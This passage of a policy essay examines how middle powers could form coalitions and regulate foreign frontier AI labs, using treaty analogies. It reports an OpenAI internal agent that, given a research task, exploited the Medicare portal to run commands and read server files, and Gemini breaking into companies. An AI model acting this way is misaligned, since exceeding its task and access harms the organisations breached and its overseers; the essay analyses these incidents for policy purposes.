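A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why few governments would join such a coalition alone, though many might join together. Suppose a state joins if the coalition's chance of success, multiplied by the value of success to that state, exceeds what it expects to lose from the measures and from retaliation.

In a hypothetical group of identical states, success is worth 100 billion euros to each. The trade measures cost each member 10 billion, and the members equally share a total of 60 billion in expected retaliation. The chance of success rises as more states join.

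| Members | Chance of success | Expected benefit to each | Cost of measures | Share of retaliation | Net result for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 | 10 | 60 | −68 |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 20 | −20 |
| 5 | 25% | 25 | 10 | 12 | +3 |
| 7 | 40% | 40 | 10 | 8.6 | +21.4 |
| 8 | 45% | 45 | 10 | 7.5 | +27.5 |

A state acting alone loses 68 billion, and three states acting together still lose 20 billion each. With five, every member gains slightly, and with eight, every member gains a lot. No state wants to be among the first three, so the coalition may never form even though eight states would benefit from it. A clause that delays the measures until enough states have joined solves this problem by letting governments sign early without taking a loss. The 20% thresholds in the superintelligence plan serve this purpose.

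The coalition might still fall apart afterwards. If one of the eight members left, the other seven would have a 40% chance of success. The state that left would be as safe as everyone else if they succeeded, so its expected benefit would be 40 billion at no cost, compared with 27.5 billion if it stayed. To keep it in, the other members would need to threaten a penalty of more than 12.5 billion.

Washington could also direct all its retaliation at one member. That state would face 70 billion in costs for a benefit of 45 billion, and would leave unless the others compensated it. If each of the other seven paid it 7.5 billion, all eight would again have equal shares. But they would have to agree on the payments before the pressure began.

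Clubs for access or independence should be easier to hold together than a coalition for restraint, whose main benefit goes to everyone. If a club provides computing time or a shared model, its members can deny that benefit to a state that leaves, which then gets nothing instead of 40 billion.

The model treats all members as equal, but some matter more than others. A coalition on chips might need the Netherlands and South Korea far more than it needed five other countries, and Washington would know which governments to pressure. The model also assumes that governments agree on what success is worth. A minister who thinks superintelligence is science fiction will see almost no benefit in joining, however many other countries do.

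### Two clubs already recruiting

Any new coalition would have to recruit governments that the United States and China are also courting. The American initiative is Pax Silica, which focuses on supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) reports that seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025 and 25 had signed by August 2026. The Philippine Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) counted 24 signatories in October, with Taiwan taking part without signing. The EU joined in June, after France initially opposed the idea.

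The declaration is not binding, but the group is getting more organised. On 15 November the United States and nine other members signed a second text in San Francisco, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The signatories include Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, but not the Netherlands or the EU. They call the protection of sensitive technology "a shared endeavor" and plan working groups on supply chains and security. The text sets no limits on frontier development.

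China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based in Shanghai. The first 29 countries to sign its founding agreement included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry said WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

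WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, so it has more legal force than Pax Silica's declaration, but its stated aims are cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Many members probably joined for practical help. Global Times lists separate Chinese offers to developing countries, including 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out that no member of the G7 or the EU was among the first 29 signatories. UA.News reports that China has since invited the European Commission and the United States.

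Washington may try to make governments choose between the two. The State Department's draft letter would go to the 35 countries that signed a separate American statement on AI opportunities. The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* quotes the draft's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". An American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

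Kazakhstan is the obvious target of US pressure. In October it was the only Pax Silica signatory that also belonged to WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. It has minerals that the United States wants, which may be why it could join both. Uzbekistan is also a WAICO member and wants closer ties with Washington. Both countries reacted coolly to news of the letter, according to bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

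The letter's objection to "duplicative initiatives" could also cover a coalition of middle powers, but the United States does not seem to have applied it that way so far. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control in September and the San Francisco text in November. However, the Call for Control imposes no burden on the United States. A coalition that withheld chips or machines would need Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. All three are already in Pax Silica, though the Netherlands takes part through the EU.

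## What changes when companies hold the capabilities?

A government that joined the landmine treaty could order its own army to destroy its mines. But private companies keep frontier AI models on their servers, and a treaty does not bind those companies until a state with jurisdiction over them writes it into national law. Non-developer states often have a legal basis for regulating a foreign laboratory whose systems harm them, but they usually lack the evidence and the practical means to enforce their rules. Australia was in this position in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website and the government did not learn of it for almost three months.

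The weapons bans affected private manufacturers only in the states that joined, so Textron kept making cluster munitions in the United States until 2016. Nearly all frontier AI developers are in states that probably wouldn't join an AI treaty.

### When a state can regulate a foreign laboratory

International law treats making a rule and enforcing it as separate powers. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice gave states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Australia can therefore make it a crime to break into its servers from California, but its police cannot search an office in San Francisco without US permission.

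A state has the most control over what is in its territory. It can license, inspect or close any data centre there, whoever owns it. Nationality also lets a state regulate its citizens and companies abroad. Canada could forbid Canadian engineers from working on a banned project in California, though it would struggle to punish them until they came home.

A state can also regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, an American court applied American competition law to an agreement that foreign companies had made abroad to limit aluminium imports. The United States would therefore find it hard to object to the principle, but governments still argue about how direct and serious the effects must be. A break-in at a government server is a fairly clear case, while a training run that might one day cause a catastrophe is much less clear.

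The EU's AI Act bases jurisdiction on access to its market. This is easier to defend than a claim based on effects, because the company has chosen to sell in that market, and easier to enforce, because the state can stop the sales. However, a break-in can affect a country where the developer sells nothing, and the system responsible may not be a product.

### The home state's duty to prevent harm

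The government with the most control over a laboratory also has some duty to protect other countries from it. The United States helped establish this rule in a dispute with Canada over a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not permit activity on its territory if there is clear and convincing evidence that fumes from it cause serious injury in another state. The tribunal required Canada to pay compensation and the smelter to limit its emissions. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice stated a more general duty not to knowingly let others use one's territory to violate the rights of other states.

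The duty requires reasonable care and does not make a government responsible for everything a company does. A government that had no reason to know about a break-in has probably not breached the duty. The harm must also be serious, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy. States have accepted a similar standard for computer networks, but only as one of the voluntary norms of 2015, and they disagree about whether it is also binding law.

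Australia would also have trouble finding a court. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, and China has not accepted it, so Australia would normally need either government's consent to sue it there.

American law gives foreign victims little help in the meantime. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the reports go to the state's emergency services office. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach probably did not qualify.

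### The Medicare portal

The agent had the ordinary task of researching public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

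There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
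| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |
| 23 September | Albanese announces it in New York | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations | 145 |

*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) argues that OpenAI may not have intended what its software did, but was responsible for telling the government once it knew. OpenAI sent its notice to an address that Services Australia uses for tip-offs from the public. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (HeadTopics) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,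 about a week before the company notified the government. By then OpenAI had known of the breach for several weeks.

Australia caused a smaller part of the delay. Staff at Services Australia did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear at the October hearing in Sydney and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the affected organisations, but had learned to give notice even with partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI had reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours because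 it now monitored models in real time during tests.

OpenAI has faced no legal penalty in Australia. According to HeadTopics, the federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Services Australia could have reported one, so the lack of a report was an Australian choice. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) covers calls for a prosecution.

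Australia probably had jurisdiction, because its Criminal Code covers computer offences committed abroad if they have a result in Australia. But the offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI's staff had asked for spending figures. No court has considered whether the agent broke the law, and Australian courts can sometimes infer a company's intent from its corporate culture, so HeadTopics goes too far in writing that the agent broke no current law.

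One of the review's recommendations would address this gap. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the proposal to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm and which "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would then have to examine the company's precautions instead of its intentions. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024.

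The Australian government's announcement was firmer than the recommendations behind it. Albanese said companies would have to report breaches and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The recommendation asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027, but the announcement was already a change of direction, because the government had previously said, in response to a Senate report, that it would keep building on existing law.

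### What Australia could not see or compel

At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia had records only of what reached its server. OpenAI had the agent's instructions, its intermediate steps and any record of what else it had tried.

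Getting those records would not have been enough either. OpenAI said it was searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few governments could repeat that search. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites, which may well be right, but Australia had no independent way to check.

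A committee in Sydney also has no practical way to make someone in California testify. An agreement between Australia and the United States lets Australian investigators order some data directly from American communications providers, but they may not use the agreement to target American companies. An Australian Senate committee faced a milder form of this problem in 2024. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* quotes the committee's complaint about the "disappointing avoidance" of its questions on AI models.

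CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* describes existing Australian reporting duties for operators of certain critical infrastructure. These duties apply to a hospital or power company that suffers an attack, not to the developer whose agent carried it out. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they can currently choose whether to notify the victims and that they would welcome a law.

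If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the access. A deadline that starts with discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, so Australia would need to require developers to monitor their agents, and someone would have to check that they did. Albanese's government is considering independent evaluation and security controls throughout development, which would help if the law can reach a laboratory in California.

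### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best precedent for international inspection of private companies. Chemical plants use some of the same substances that weapons makers need. Each party must pass laws requiring its companies to declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and international inspectors can then visit those plants. For many chemicals with limited commercial uses, the threshold is one tonne a year and inspectors usually give 48 hours' notice.

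American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly out of self-interest. From 2000, the convention would ban trade in some listed chemicals with states outside it. The American industry association warned that staying out could cost its members as much as $600 million a year in sales, and it lobbied the Senate to ratify. AI companies might likewise support a treaty if they would lose customers when their country stayed out.

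Inspectors can visit American and Chinese chemical plants only because both countries joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and both may stay out of a treaty on AI. The chemical inspections also interfered little with most companies' business, because those companies were not trying to sell weapons. In AI, the most dangerous capability may be part of the product that earns the most money. Inspectors can also identify a banned chemical when they find one, but specialists may disagree about what an AI model can do.

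Inspectors' access to American sites is limited even though the United States has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site on another party's territory, but none has ever done so. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds. A president would probably want the same power over inspections of a frontier AI laboratory.

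### Ships from non-party states

Port-state control is a closer analogy because it applies treaty standards to ships from countries that never accepted them. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, parties must not give ships from non-party states "more favourable treatment". An inspector boards a ship in port, checks its documents and equipment, and can detain it until the owner fixes a serious defect.

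Even the United States adjusts to this system. It has not ratified the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which sets working conditions for crews, but its Coast Guard offers voluntary inspections and certificates so that American shipowners can show foreign ports that their ships meet the standards. American officials might one day certify frontier models for export similarly, without joining any treaty.

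The comparison with shipping fails at inspection, because a ship has to enter the port, while a model can stay on a server in Virginia and send only its answers to customers in Sydney. The Australian government can test the service or block it, but it cannot detain the model or examine how the company made it. Ships also have to visit ports to earn money, while a developer can use a model internally for months. Most shipping nations have already accepted the main conventions, so outsiders are a minority of the ships that port inspectors deal with. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI treaty, nearly every frontier model would come from a country outside it.

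### Tobacco companies and influence

The World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention addresses a different weakness, the influence of companies on the governments that regulate them. Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Its guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary, to make those meetings public and to refuse partnerships. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. China joined, although its government owns the world's largest cigarette maker.

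The treaty also helped Uruguay defend its health warnings and packaging rules against an investment claim by Philip Morris. In 2016 the tribunal ruled for Uruguay and cited the treaty in support of those measures. A treaty on AI testing could help a middle power in a similar dispute, even if the company's home state had not joined.

Australia's dealings with OpenAI show why someone might want an Article 5.3 for AI. Capital Brief's *OpenAI enlists local lobbyist as regulation looms* reported that OpenAI hired a lobbying firm about a year and a half after ChatGPT reached the country. Emails released by the industry department (DISR, 2026) show that an OpenAI representative sent Australian officials drafts of a press release and blog post the evening before a joint event in December 2025. This is ordinary practice between companies and governments, and it does not show that OpenAI obtained any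 favour.

A strict separation would be a mistake for AI, though. Cigarettes harm people when used as intended, so a health ministry has little to gain from working with tobacco companies. Governments want to use AI, and its developers often know the most about its faults. OpenAI's email is again the clearest example, since Australia needed the company's help to learn that it had a problem. Narrower rules would suit AI better, such as disclosing meetings with developers and barring them from choosing or paying the evaluators that a regulator relies on.

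### What outsiders can check

Governments and independent researchers can learn a fair amount without a developer's consent, particularly about hardware.

| Evidence | What it can show | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | Roughly how much computing power reaches a country | Smuggled chips, and what buyers use the rest for |
| Satellite images, building permits and power connections | The size of a data centre | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
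| Released models | Abilities and safeguards of the version on sale | Internal versions |
| Records on victims' servers | Attempts to break in | Often, who was running the agent |
| Incident reports | What the developer found and disclosed | What it missed or kept quiet |

A site's electricity supply limits how much training it can do. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 41 days. An outsider who knew the site's power supply could therefore estimate that it can complete at most eight such runs a year, but the company might have used the chips to answer customers' questions instead. The outsider would also need to know which chips the site uses, because newer ones do more work with the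 same electricity.

Chips could in principle keep secure records of the work they do, which would let an inspector check a declared training run. But Nvidia would have to build in the feature, or the US government would have to require it. Non-developer states would still depend on American cooperation, but they would no longer depend on the laboratory alone.

Independent researchers have found attempted break-ins that the developer had not disclosed. Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) reports that Transluce, an AI research lab, identified attempts in May against an American university's digital library and an American public data site. But when agents tried to hack a Canadian government site, Transluce could say only that their tactics resembled earlier OpenAI activity, and it did not "confidently attribute"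 the attempts to OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Journalists can sometimes force a disclosure too, when they already have a reason to ask. After questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google revealed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

Outsiders can test a released model, but OpenAI's internal Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of the public versions, so testing those versions more thoroughly would not have shown how the agent would behave. To assess that, an evaluator needs access to the internal model, its test results, the records of what agents did and the staff who ran them. The evaluation group METR had this kind of access at Anthropic because the company invited it. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed employees.

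### Depending on the supplier

Australia also has to regulate companies whose services it buys. Its Department of Veterans' Affairs has tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a search tool built on an OpenAI model, and has built another tool on a government AI platform that runs on Microsoft's cloud, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*. Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025) reports that OpenAI was the only bidder invited for that contract. These purchases are still small, and OpenAI's first contract, with the Treasury, was worth only $50,000.

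A government's dependence on an AI supplier limits its choices once replacing that supplier would interrupt important work. A minister deciding whether to suspend a developer would then have to consider the effect on hospitals or benefit offices that use its model. The supplier's own government can also cut off access, as the United States did for foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

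Governments can limit this risk by using frontier models only where they need them. Australia's Department of Home Affairs has told agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" against cyberattacks and recommends fixing basic security first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. A public agency can also keep its data in a form that other suppliers can use, and require its supplier by contract to report incidents. An Australian court could enforce that requirement against the supplier's local business without a new AI law.

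The Australian government also wants leading developers to build data centres in the country, including some for training frontier models. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* describes this partly as insurance against losing access in a conflict or diplomatic dispute. Australia could also inspect data centres on its own territory. But the chips and the company would remain subject to American law, so local hosting would not guarantee access.

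Investment also gives companies a reason to expect lighter rules. HeadTopics suggests that threatening executives with prison could discourage them from approving Australian data centres. Marles, the deputy prime minister, has said Australia cannot run away from AI and must engage with the frontier companies to shape it.

### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model lets a country avoid depending on a single supplier. Once an agency has downloaded the weights, no foreign company or government can switch off its copy. Researchers can also examine the model directly instead of sending it questions through the developer's service.

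The developer cannot withdraw it either. A regulator can order a company to stop offering the file, but people who already have copies can pass them on. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, usually at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. If someone then uses it to break into a government server, there may be no company with records of what happened. Australia learned about the Medicare breach from the developer's own review, but developers don't review what a model does on someone else's machine.

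Running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A criminal group could rent that many. Governments could ask cloud companies to check who their customers are. This would not affect people who own their machines, though, and smaller models need far less hardware.

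The most useful time to act is therefore before release. A market access rule could require outside testing of open models as well as closed ones, but a developer in China or the United States could still publish the weights on a server in its own country. If open models reach the abilities of today's closed ones within a year, rules that cover only closed models will give governments some time to repair their systems but will not keep those abilities from spreading.

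### Companies as signatories

Companies cannot join a treaty as states do, but they can sign political declarations, as ten of them did with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Signing avoids the delay of national law and gets a promise from the people who control the models. But a company can stop honouring that promise without breaking any treaty, and it helps write the standard by which others will judge it.

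Domestic law can give such promises some force. American consumer law forbids deceptive commercial claims, and securities law forbids materially misleading statements to investors. Securities law matters more for Anthropic since it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Regulators or shareholders might have a case if the company falsely said it had tested a model, but they would have a much weaker one if it openly changed its policy.

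Anthropic has changed a commitment before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2025 the company released a model under the third level without having fully defined the fourth. Anthropic answered that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version included capability thresholds for the fourth level. The original promise had also covered more detailed warning signs. A company may have good reasons to revise a policy when it learns more, but Anthropic did not need anyone else's agreement to make this change.

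### The announcements of 30 November 2026

Anthropic's latest steps are more concrete than most declarations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models, Business Standard reports. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues.

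On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required at each threshold. They have not yet made these limits measurable. OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, and it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

These decisions probably put the companies at some disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though possibly for other reasons.

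The six-week delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that once took 12 months would take six, or seven and a half with the delay. The delay also applies only to the newest model, so researchers can keep using older ones to speed up their work.

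Voluntary steps have the advantage of speed. OpenAI cut the time it took to report a known breach from 30 days to 48 hours or less, well before the Australian parliament had a bill to debate. Its engineers could also install real-time monitoring without waiting for officials to decide what to require. A law written in the same month might have required the wrong safeguard.

However, no company can make its competitors show the same restraint. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He wants governments to require independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to let regulators block releases, internal use and even training if the risks are unacceptable. That goes well beyond what Australia or the EU can enforce against a laboratory in California. The United States could enforce such a law but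 has not passed one, so Anthropic will not need any government's approval if it decides in January that its new model is ready for training.
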